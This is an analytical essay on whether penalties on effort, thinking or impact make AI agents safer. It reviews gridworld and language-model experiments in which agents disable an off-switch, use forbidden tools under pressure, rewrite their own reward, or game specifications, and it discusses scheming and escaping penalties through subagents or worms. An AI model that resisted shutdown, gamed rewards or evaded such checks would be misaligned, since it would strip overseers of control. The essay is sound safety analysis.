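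In the off-switch world, the direct route takes eight steps and passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode, which represents people switching it off. The agent can disable the off-switch by stepping on a button, but this unsafe route takes 12 steps. A2C learned to press the button despite the penalty of one point per step, because a frozen agent keeps losing points until the episode ends after 100 steps. The direct route therefore scores 42 or −100 with equal probability, an average of −29, while the button route always scores 38.

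With a penalty of λ points per step, the direct route averages 25 − 54λ points and the button route averages 50 − 12λ. The button route therefore leads by 25 points with no penalty and by 67 when λ is 1. A penalty on elapsed time can give an agent an extra reason to stop people from interrupting it. A penalty on only the agent's own moves would have the opposite effect, because pressing the button takes more moves. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as expected in theory from the way it learns.

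### Language-model agents in a hurry

Several recent experiments have tested whether AI agents built on language models take harmful shortcuts when time or resources run short. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models 5,874 simulated tasks in computer security, biology, chemistry and self-replication. In each task, the model had a safe tool, a forbidden tool that would do the same job, and a warning about the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The forbidden tool took less work because it needed no input, while the safe tool needed information that the model might first have to look up with other tools.

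If the model didn't use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 messages of increasing urgency. There were six kinds of pressure. In the time version, the deadline went from more than six months away to less than an hour away. In the resource version, the model's remaining processing capacity fell from at least 95% to under 1%. In other versions, for example, the messages included threats to replace the model or offers of more power. For some of the models, the table gives the share of tasks in which they used the forbidden tool.

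| Model | No pressure | Pressure up to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these figures.

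However, the safe tool in this experiment always returned an error, so a model that followed the rules could not finish the task. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model breaks a rule to avoid failing, whereas the brush-burning agent can succeed either way and skips the precautions to save effort. The figures in the last column cover up to 13 rounds of messages, while those without pressure cover one, so having more chances to break the rule may explain some of the increase. The pressure probably mattered too, because for some models over 90% of the violations came immediately after a new message.

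*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes the link with effort more directly. When a time limit or step budget is too tight for all the required checks, an agent has to skip some of them or fail the task. In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight. The fastest train arrives five hours late, so the agent books a flight "as an exception". Under high pressure, the share of safety constraints that GPT-4o satisfied fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, while its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Llama 3 70B also became less safe and slightly more successful, but the other three models did worse on both measures, so pressure seems to have made their work worse in general. Some of the tasks had no solution within the rules, and the right response was to refuse.

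Newer models don't always respond to pressure this way. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares eight models in simulated economies, with and without pressure from other characters to break the rules. Pressure raised o3-mini's violation rate from 18.0% to 33.2%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell from 11.4% to 9.4% and GLM-5's from 10.1% to 7.8%. The pressure was social and unrelated to effort, but the result is a reason not to assume that current models will show the large increases seen in 2024 and 2025 models.

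None of these experiments tests an effort penalty. They put pressure in the prompt, which a trained model reads without any change to its objective. An effort penalty is part of the objective, so it changes how the agent ranks every plan, or what training rewards. A message about a deadline may also indicate how badly somebody wants the task done, which is closer to raising U than to raising λ. The experiments are some evidence that agents give up safety rules, among other things, when following them is slow or impossible, but they are only indirect evidence about what an agent trained with an effort penalty would do.

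### What checking costs

Some developers do train language models with something close to U − λC. They want to stop models from reasoning at needless length, so they reward short answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − γ × length

where γ is a small number and length is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the response. Suppose that γ is 0.0001 and a model gives 2,000-token answers that are right 90% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If it spends another 500 tokens checking each answer, a correct one earns only 0.75, so the check is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy above 96%. A check that caught half the errors would raise it to 95%, and training would discourage it.

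*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often makes models perform worse, though this finding is about correct answers rather than harm. The paper proposes a training method that combines a length penalty with a separate reward for safety, which another model assesses. In the field example, a similar safety reward would give the agent a reason to cut the firebreak.

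Some checking isn't worth the effort, though. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a study of the reusable instructions that people give to AI agents, lists excessive verification among the largest sources of needless procedure. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measures what checking costs for agents that fix software. One method that scores whole attempts solved 74.30% of problems at about 4.19 times the basic cost, while a model that had learned to check only the decisions that mattered solved 74.27% at 1.13 times. A developer under pressure to save effort could choose the second method and still solve almost as many problems.

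That saving was possible because the checks served the goal, so the researchers could measure how much each method added to the number of solved problems and drop the checks that added nothing. The same procedure would also remove a check that only protected other people's files, because it wouldn't increase the number of solved problems.

### Drexler's argument for cost pressure

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that strongly optimizing AI systems for a limited task can make them safer, partly because pressure to save resources leaves them less able to do anything else. A bus designed to carry passengers will never set a land speed record. Similarly, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route, because route planning would take resources that don't improve its translations. Drexler also argues that working out a perverse plan takes resources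 that such a system may not have.

An effort penalty can make the plan in the field example safer in one respect. Suppose the agent could also spray weedkiller on all the neighbouring land, so that no seeds blow in. This takes 20 units of effort and adds 0.002 to the chance of success. An agent without a penalty would spray, but any λ above 0.0001 rules it out. If λ is between 0.0001 and 0.0025, the agent leaves the neighbours' land unsprayed but still burns the field in strips, without a firebreak.

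Many other extreme plans, such as turning all reachable matter into pink cars, also take more effort than ordinary ones. When a plan would nearly always succeed without its harmful steps, the penalty removes those steps for the same reason it removes precautions.

But Drexler expects optimization to reduce risk when the task is limited in space, time and scope, and when the objective "assigns costs to both resource use and unintended human-relevant effects". The second of these is a penalty on impact, for which he refers to Armstrong and Levinstein's work. An agent with both penalties would have a reason to cut the firebreak. His examples also mostly concern what developers build into a system. A translation system that can't plan routes can't cause harm by planning bad ones, however many resources it uses. U − λC, by contrast, applies to an agent that may already have broad abilities, and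 penalizes it only for using them.

### Whether effort and impact rise together

Drexler's argument and the field example are compatible because they concern different sets of plans. A plan succeeds if its expected utility is within some small amount ε of the best available. Between any two successful plans, the agent chooses the one with less effort whenever their efforts differ by more than ε/λ, which is one unit when ε and λ are both 0.01. Effort therefore almost entirely determines which successful plan the agent chooses. The penalty leads it to a gentler plan if impact rises with effort across these plans, and to a more destructive one if impact falls as effort rises.

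An effort penalty can fail to limit impact even when effort and impact generally rise together. For example, among a thousand successful plans, more effort might always mean more impact for 999 of them, while the remaining plan takes the least effort and burns down a valley. A designer who studied a random sample of 50 plans would have a 95% chance of missing that plan, and would then find that impact always rose with effort. The agent would choose it because it takes the least effort. The penalty's safety therefore depends mostly on the impact of the plans that take the least effort, and ordinary plans may be a poor guide to those.

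Whether effort and impact rise together also depends on what the effort is for. We can divide it into work that moves the task forward and care that limits the side effects:

C = W + K

where W is work and K is care. More work usually means more impact, while more care means less. When people dig gardens or paint cars by hand, the plans differ mainly in W, so plans that take less effort tend to change less. In the field example they differ mainly in K, since lighting the brush takes only one of the 30 units.

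This balance may shift as agents become more capable. Better tools and skills reduce W, sometimes to almost nothing. They can also reduce K, for instance by letting an agent test a method in a simulation instead of on a real field. But some care depends on other people or on physical processes that the agent can't speed up. A more capable agent can write to the neighbours in a second, but it still has to wait for their reply and for the embers to cool. If W falls faster than K, the agent can save a growing share of a careful plan's effort by leaving out the care.

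## Whether an agent charged for thinking would find the extreme plan

In the examples so far, the agent had a list of plans with their effort and utility, and only had to pick the best. A real agent has to think of a plan before it can choose it, and thinking takes effort. The best defence of effort penalties is that an extreme plan may take very little effort to carry out but a great deal to find, so an agent that is also charged for thinking may settle for an ordinary plan before it finds the extreme one.

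Megan Kinniment developed this defence in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022). An *embedded agent* is one whose thinking is itself part of the world it acts on, such as a process on a computer chip. Its designer can therefore make its utility depend on how it thinks. Kinniment mainly considered a penalty on the computation the agent uses to choose between actions. She points out that penalties of this type already exist on a small scale. For example, Alex Graves designed a neural network that controls how long it computes and is penalized in training for the time it takes.

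### The ticket machine

Kinniment imagines a machine that prints tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the highest. If tickets are free, the player should keep taking them, because a better one is always possible. If each ticket costs c, the player should stop at some point.

Suppose the best ticket so far is worth u. The next one beats it with probability 1 − u, and when it does, it is better by (1 − u)/2 on average. One more ticket therefore adds (1 − u)²/2 to the expected payoff. The player should stop when this is less than c, which is when

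u > 1 − √(2c)

If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. Other costs give these results:

| Cost per ticket | Stop above | Average number of tickets | Average value of the best ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.18 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.70 |

If a ticket costs more than 0.5, the player shouldn't buy even one.

The same formula solves a problem about selling a house in Ferguson's textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models*. The seller pays c for each offer and has to decide when to accept one. Ferguson shows that the best rule is the same whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer.

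In Kinniment's version for an agent, each ticket is a plan, the number on it is the plan's utility, and c is the penalty for the computing used to think of and evaluate it. The agent is still a maximizer, but it gets the highest expected score by accepting the first plan above a threshold, as a satisficer would. She suggests that this mildness might be reflectively stable, since the agent has no separate rule for moderation that it might want to remove. But as with other effort penalties, the agent has no reason to want the same mildness in a subagent.

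*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces the idea that thinking has a cost back at least to the work of Good and Simon. It distinguishes models that charge an agent for computation from models that limit how much it can compute. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of thinking.

In the ticket example, the player knows the odds without working them out, but an agent would have to estimate whether another minute of thought is worthwhile, and that estimate takes thought too. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes this paradox, in which an agent with limited resources has to solve a harder problem than an agent with unlimited ones. An agent would probably rely on a rule of thumb and might stop too early or too late, so a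 designer can't assume the threshold will be exactly 1 − √(2c).

### How a flawed penalty might protect itself

Kinniment didn't think anyone could specify a penalty on thinking without loopholes. In her example, the agent can escape the penalty by delegating its computation elsewhere, which would score extremely well. But until it does, it loses points for thinking, so it has a reason to take the first plan that is good enough, and that plan may well not be the escape. Even a "crap" penalty (her word) could therefore reduce the chance that the agent finds the loophole.

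Some invented numbers show how much protection this gives. Suppose that 20% of the plans the agent might think of are adequate and modest, 0.1% are adequate and extreme, and the rest are inadequate. The agent considers plans in random order and takes the first adequate one. The chance that this plan is extreme is

0.1 / (20 + 0.1) ≈ 0.5%

On average, the agent considers only about five plans. An agent with no penalty on thinking might consider 10,000 and would almost certainly find an extreme one. If extreme plans score highest, it would then choose one. For a single decision, the penalty reduces the chance of an extreme plan from nearly 100% to about 0.5%, and the designer doesn't have to specify which plans are extreme.

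A higher penalty gives more protection. In the ticket example, suppose the top 0.1% of plans are extreme. When c is 0.0002, 2% of plans pass the threshold, so one acceptable plan in 20 is extreme. When c is 0.18, 60% pass and only one in 600 is extreme. But the higher penalty also lowers the average utility of the agent's chosen plan from 0.99 to 0.70.

The first commenter on the post asked whether the agent would build a copy of itself without the constraint on thinking. The commenter thought it was perhaps feasible to make the agent want efficient thinking from every agent it helps to create, but this seemed hard and likely to limit what the agent could do. Kinniment replied that the post was meant to tackle this kind of problem, because the mildness might stop the agent from choosing to build such a copy. That is a fair answer if the agent has to come across the idea by chance, but the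 idea may be easy to find, since the commenter thought of it after only skimming the post.

The same commenter asked how the proposal relates to the *speed prior*, a preference for hypotheses or programs that take little computation. Kinniment said she hadn't thought much about this. Another comment suggested charging for negentropy instead of computing time or energy, to make the system "genuinely bounded". Given Armstrong's warning about limits on negentropy, this would help only if the designer also counted the negentropy that any subagent used.

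### A thousand decisions

A 0.5% risk per decision adds up. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one extreme plan in n decisions is 1 − 0.995ⁿ:

| Decisions | Chance of at least one extreme plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Kinniment recognized this problem and also conceded that one complete escape ends the protection. Once the agent can think without penalty, it has no reason to stop at the first adequate plan, and it goes back to full maximization at the next step. She wrote that if the chance of escape is constant at every step, the probability that the agent has escaped approaches 1 over time.

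A partial escape makes a full one more likely. In the ticket example, the chance that an acceptable plan is extreme is 0.001/√(2c), so it doubles whenever c falls to a quarter of its value. If an agent moves 99% of its thinking to a computer that the designer doesn't monitor, c falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the chance rises from 0.5% to 5%. Kinniment expected that such feedback could cause sudden, hard-to-foresee changes in behaviour.

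She suggested keeping the chance of escape at each step very low, limiting the number of steps, or adding some other technique. The first would be demanding, because keeping the total risk over 1,000 decisions at 1% would allow only about two extreme plans in a million, compared with one in a thousand in the example. The penalty itself might help limit the number of steps. Kinniment describes an agent that solves a series of increasingly hard puzzles and is penalized for computation. At some point, further work lowers its score, so the agent does best by using as little computation as possible from then on, perhaps by turning itself off. If the puzzles are too hard, it may give up at once.

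The 99% figure also depends on the decisions being independent, which they often wouldn't be. An agent that orders the same parts every week will probably reuse last week's plan. If 1,000 decisions involve only ten searches, the risk is 5%. But an agent that does find an extreme plan may keep using it.

Some evidence from language models suggests that a low rate of bad behaviour can be hard to eliminate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models trained on tasks that became increasingly easy to cheat at. In new tests, the models sometimes rewrote the function that determined their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. They did so less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining them not to cheat nor training them to be harmless stopped it completely. The review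 describes the training conditions as artificial, so the rate may not apply to ordinary models. But if the rate were one in a thousand, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of including at least one case.

### When searching saves effort

In the ticket example, the penalty applies only to finding a plan. Kinniment expected a real penalty to also cover the computation used in carrying out the plan, because the two are hard to separate. The penalty would then affect both how long the agent searches and which plans score well, favouring simple, fast ones. This makes it hard for a designer to set a penalty that produces the right amount of mildness without distorting the choice of plan. She suggested designing systems in which carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan.

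When a penalty covers both activities, it can give the agent a reason to search for an extreme plan. Suppose the agent already has an adequate plan and knows that a fraction p of further candidates are extreme. Each candidate takes s units of effort to consider. An extreme plan would add ΔU to the expected utility and save ΔC units of effort. Another candidate is worth considering if

p(ΔU + λΔC) > λs

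or, dividing by λ,

p(ΔU/λ + ΔC) > s

Raising λ reduces the first term in the brackets but doesn't affect the second. It increases the penalty for thinking and the value of the effort a shortcut would save by the same proportion.

In the three-plan example, the extreme plan adds 0.049 to the expected utility and saves six units of effort. If p is 0.001 and λ is 0.05, the agent keeps searching only if considering a candidate takes less than about 0.007 units. That is under a thousandth of the effort of the careful plan, so charging for thinking probably protects us here. But if the careful plan takes 10,000 units and the extreme plan still takes four, the agent would keep searching even if considering each candidate took nearly ten units. The protection is therefore weakest for long, laborious tasks, which are the ones people would most like to hand over.

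An agent that can remember its plans has another reason to search. Suppose considering a candidate plan takes one unit of effort, and finding an extreme plan takes 1,000 units on average. If the plan saves six units each time the agent uses it, then by the 167th task it has saved more effort than the search took. Tests on single tasks wouldn't reveal this incentive, just as they wouldn't reveal the incentive to build a subagent.

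Experiments on language models show a related pattern, although they didn't involve an effort penalty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on chains of up to seven tasks. Models rarely took illegitimate shortcuts in chains of one or two tasks, but the rate rose sharply at five and then levelled off. The paper interprets the jump as models switching from checking their work to producing it without checking. Shortcuts were also much more common in models whose later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning for reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none in any of the four families of tasks.

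### Plans that need no search

The 0.1% figure treats the agent's ideas as random draws from all possible plans. This might be roughly right for an agent that starts with no knowledge. But a model trained on a large part of the internet has read about computer worms, forest fires and AI systems that copy themselves, and can recall these ideas at once. If the extreme plan makes up 5% of the ideas that come to it, and adequate modest plans still make up 20%, the agent will choose the extreme plan in one decision out of five.

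Other people have already done part of the search for an extreme plan, as when they publish a design for a worm. Training did more of it before the agent started the task. A penalty on the agent's current thinking doesn't count any of this earlier work. Kinniment listed the computation used in training among the things she hadn't yet worked out.

Joe Carlsmith considers a similar question in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He asks whether a model might *scheme*, that is, pretend to behave well in training so that it can gain power later, and whether the extra thinking would put it at a disadvantage. He thinks it is plausibly quite easy for a model to notice that scheming would serve its goals. The model may have read about the idea, perhaps in his report. When he asked GPT-4 what "deceptive alignment" meant, it gave a detailed explanation.

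Carlsmith also roughly estimated how much computation scheming takes. If a model can do up to 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input and needs ten to decide to scheme, the decision uses about 0.1% of its computation. He thought this disadvantage probably outweighs a schemer's advantage of having a simpler goal, but warned that noise in training could outweigh differences this small. Developers could strengthen the pressure against scheming by giving models less time or computation, though he noted that this starts to resemble simply using less capable models.

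*Reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have far more room for such thinking. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that the effort of thinking doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In its thought experiment, such a model begins training with a short passage of scheming at the top of its reasoning, and the training mildly penalizes length. The post forecasts a 75% chance that training would not remove the scheming, but it reports no test of this.

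Even so, the post argues that scheming is less likely than its author once thought. Reasoning models learn most of what they know from human writing, and people solving a maths problem rarely start plotting to take over the world. If the post is right, models do tend to think of ordinary plans first, and Kinniment's argument depends on something like this. But the protection then comes from what the model has read, not from the charge for thinking. One commenter disputed part of the evidence, pointing to an OpenAI model that had reasoned explicitly and at length about how it would be graded. The author replied that those examples came from tests designed to tempt the model.

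### Getting the details right

Thinking of an extreme plan is much easier than developing a version that works. Almost anybody can think of releasing a computer worm, but a working worm needs a suitable flaw in a widely used program and code that exploits it.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* considers this objection, without endorsing it, for a language model that might invent a disastrous plan in ten seconds. According to the objection, the plan would surely fail on some detail, because the model doesn't know the layout of the machines in a particular factory or countless other facts that never appeared in its training data. An agent that can search the web or run tests can find out many of these facts, but the penalty also applies to the effort this takes.

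Carlsmith draws a similar distinction for scheming. It may be easy for a model to notice that scheming would be useful, but it would also have to verify that a chance to escape was real, while people monitored it and set traps. He compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into committing crimes. A model can decide once to behave well for now and store that decision, but it may have to check for an opportunity many times.

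Charging an agent for working out details protects us better against self-sustaining processes than against subagents. Someone who releases a worm has to get most of the details right beforehand, because the worm can't redesign itself. A capable subagent can work out the missing details after it starts, as Clippy's robot did when it listened for the right door, so the agent needs only enough detail to start the subagent.

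The agent may also act on a plan whose details are wrong, because it accepts any plan that it *expects* to be adequate and checking the details further takes effort. A half-finished extreme plan might fail harmlessly, but it could also do a lot of damage without achieving the goal.

### Whether less thinking means less cheating

Experiments on *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the definition of its task, partly test the claim that models need to think hard to find undesirable plans. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds into text for language models. The models got high visible rewards and poor scores on the hidden safety measure without any training on these tasks, unlike the algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained. In some cases where a model appeared to act safely, it had merely misunderstood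 the task.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) varied how much models thought. According to the paper, more thinking might lead models to reconsider if they exploit flaws on impulse, but should make the problem worse if they exploit flaws through deliberate reasoning. All six models in the comparison exploited flaws more often at high reasoning effort than at low, which is consistent with Kinniment's argument. But the effect was weak, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six. Every model also exploited flaws less often with more thinking in at least one test environment. In a simulated sales job, for example, Claude models cheated less when they thought more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. A penalty on thinking might therefore make the same model safer at one task and less safe at another.

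## Measures that count what the agent sets in motion

A charge for thinking applies only to the agent's own thinking. Most of the other charges described so far also count only what the agent itself uses, not what everyone and everything else uses as a result. The exception is a charge for elapsed time, which applies whoever does the work but doesn't measure how much happens at once. A designer might hope to cover what these charges miss by charging for something else.

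The obvious candidates are all things that the agent itself uses up, and each of them leaves some extreme plan cheap:

| What the designer charges for | A plan that defeats the charge |
|---|---|
| Computation | Send the problem to a model on somebody else's computers |
| Energy | Drop a match in a dry forest |
| Money | Release a worm, so that the owners of infected computers pay the bills |
| Number of actions | Press the one button that starts an automated factory |
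| Length of instructions | Write a very short program that runs for an astronomically long time, like the busy beaver machines |

Adding the charges together doesn't help, because every charge can be small for the same plan. Releasing a worm like Slammer takes one action, a packet of 404 bytes, no money, and hardly any computation or energy.

### One bit that blacks out a million homes

Limiting the length of instructions looks like the most promising of these, because an agent that can say very little seems unable to do much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers a related idea, penalizing an agent for its *empowerment*, which is roughly the number of bits that its actions could pass on to the future state of the world. An agent locked in a small room has more empowerment if it has a key. The penalty would keep agents out of positions from which they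 could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there.

An agent with n possible actions has at most log₂ n bits of empowerment. Suppose its only choice is whether to press a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes. Then n is 2 and its empowerment is at most one bit, the same as if the button controlled a desk lamp. An agent that controls ten desk lamps separately can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns, so it has ten bits of empowerment. A penalty on empowerment would be ten times as large for the lamps as for the blackout.

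The measure can also overstate an agent's impact. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is as high as it can be, although it changes only a notebook. Penalizing empowerment might also lead an agent to break a vase now so that it can't break it later. Amodei and colleagues still found empowerment encouraging, because it shows that a simple formula can capture a very general idea of influence. But the formula measures how precisely the agent controls the world, and doesn't account for what a switch is connected to, which determines how much harm it can do.

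### Charging for everybody's effort

The designer could penalize the agent for all the effort that follows from its choice, no matter who or what does the work. For Slammer, that would include every packet the infected computers sent. For a subagent, it would include all the subagent's thinking, counted in full, so the agent could no longer lower its own penalty by building a worker without an effort penalty.

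An agent's actions also cause people to think. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment wrote that it seems very difficult to make an agent responsible for the thinking it delegates, or that its successors do, without also making it responsible for all future human thinking. Suppose an agent has to plan a wedding. It could email a professional planner who does the whole job, or it could send the couple a draft that they discuss all evening. In both cases the agent sends a few paragraphs and people spend hours thinking. A designer would want to charge the agent for the planner's hours, which replace its own, but not for the couple's. No meter can distinguish the two, and an agent charged for both has a reason to leave the couple out of the decision. The charge for good medical advice would be even larger if the advice let a patient live another forty years, because it would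 include all the thinking the patient did in that time.

The designer can at least avoid charging for work people would have done anyway, by subtracting the effort the world would have spent if the agent had done nothing. The charge then depends on a difference, which can be negative. Suppose a delivery company would have used 100 units of effort without the agent, and λ is 0.01. A *signed* charge multiplies λ by the change in effort, an *absolute* charge multiplies λ by the size of the change in either direction, and a *one-sided* charge applies only to increases.

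| Plan | Total effort | Signed charge | Absolute charge | One-sided charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the staff out of the building | 60 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Find the drivers shorter routes | 60 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Lock the staff out and start a subagent that uses 40 units | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a signed charge, the agent gains 0.4 points for stopping people from working, and it would gain more if it could stop everyone. The absolute charge removes that incentive, but it penalizes the shorter routes just as heavily, although they harm nobody. The one-sided charge penalizes neither the shorter routes nor the lockout.

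None of the three charges applies to the last plan, in which the subagent's work exactly replaces the work the staff would have done. To charge for this plan, the designer has to record the two changes separately, as 40 units lost in one place and 40 gained in another, which gives a charge of 0.8. That requires a list of the parts of the world to compare, an estimate of how each would have gone without the agent, and a rule for adding up the differences. Together, these three things make up a measure of impact. Effort was originally attractive because a designer could read it off an electricity meter, whereas what would have happened without the agent has to be estimated.

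### The world with the AI and without it

Armstrong and Levinstein start from the comparison between worlds instead of deriving it from effort. In their formula, u − μR, the penalty R depends on how much turning the AI on changes the future. To give the AI a definite alternative to reason about, they imagine that the activation signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X that it doesn't.

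Comparing the two futures atom by atom would be hopeless, because everything the AI does moves some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible world w by a list of values V(w), covering millions or billions of varied facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is then

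R = the largest value, over all w, of |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

which is the biggest change that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be on the list, because it differs whenever the AI is on. The consumption of the whole county can be, if the AI's share gets lost in the noise. So the quantity that an effort penalty would naturally charge for is one that this measure has to leave out.

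Because R uses probabilities, it mostly leaves out consequences that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose vote then decides a close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the AI's impact should count as low.

But the same feature can hide a destructive process. Suppose that without the AI there are 1,000 equally likely combinations of values, and the AI sets off a chaotic process that leads instead to one of 1,000 entirely different, equally likely combinations. No combination's probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001 even though the two futures have nothing in common. Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest would solve this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work.

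A version of R that adds up the changes would rise as a worm, a forest fire or a maximizer spread, because R measures the state of the world regardless of who changed it. Armstrong later judged that an agent could build a subagent under this measure but would not escape the penalty by doing so. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI might gain control of the world and then set all the listed values to whatever the penalty requires, so the list has to be long enough to catch the AI before it gains that control. They also could not fully rule out problems if the AI modified the prediction methods it uses to calculate R.

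A measure this broad also blocks a lot of useful work. An AI with a low-impact penalty would refuse to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, because saving the Earth is a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which works out one coordinate and cares only about the case in which the other AI is off. In that case the laser misses, so each AI counts its own answer as low-impact. People can then combine the two answers to hit the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other.

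### Charging for the effort of putting things back

Another approach bases the penalty on the effort needed to undo what the agent did. Leike and colleagues mention that one could define side effects by how much effort it takes to return to an earlier state. An agent can start a forest fire with one match, but restoring the forest takes decades, so the plans least affected by a penalty on the agent's own effort can receive the largest penalty under this measure.

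Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked this out for agents in small grid worlds. They define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest achievable expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor, such as 0.99. (This R has nothing to do with the penalty in u − μR.) A state ten steps away then has a reachability of 0.90, a state 100 steps away has 0.37, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. With γ equal to 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, only whether the agent can get there at all.

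The simplest penalty is one minus the reachability of the *baseline*, Krakovna and colleagues' term for the state the agent should be able to return to. Any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break the other ninety-nine without increasing its penalty. In the box world, too, the agent can't exactly restore the starting position after either route, so both routes incur the full penalty and the agent has no reason to choose the gentler one.

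*Relative reachability* fixes this by considering every state the agent might want to reach, and not just the baseline:

d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

An agent is in a room with two vases that it can break but not mend. If we consider only whether each vase is broken, the room has four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them from the baseline, where both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4, or 0.75.

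The second vase therefore adds to the penalty, but only half as much as the first. By the same calculation, k broken vases give a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. This matters for processes that spread. If nobody could clean an infected computer, a worm that infected ten computers would give a penalty of 0.999, and one that infected 75,000 would give hardly any more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback, and well-chosen weights could make the penalty for the larger outbreak clearly higher.

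### Sushi, a vase and a box

The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the formula. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent that has to preserve access to the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because nobody can bring it back once the person has eaten it.

Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline removes that incentive but creates another. In the vase world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Agents with this baseline and a discounted penalty took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. The researchers call this *offsetting*. It resembles the plan in which a subagent's work cancels out the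 work of the people it locks out.

The *stepwise* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step. Relative reachability with this baseline scored at or near the best possible result in all three worlds. In the box world, the penalty per step was the same as before and favoured the shorter, harmful route. An agent with only that penalty pushed the box into the corner, while an agent that also had the reachability penalty, which penalises lost options, took the longer route.

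The tests favored the method. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden safety measure. A designer who had such a measure for the real world could simply give it to the agent. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impossible in worlds much larger than the tiny grids used in the tests.

"Doing nothing" can itself be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, and compared with that crash, spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping is far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

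### Attainable utility preservation

A state is a very fine-grained thing to want to get back to, and few people care about the exact position of every object. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed charging the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. They call the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

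penalty(s, a) = the sum, over the auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect if it devoted itself to goal i afterwards. The agent's score for the action is

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is now the reward for the main task and scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

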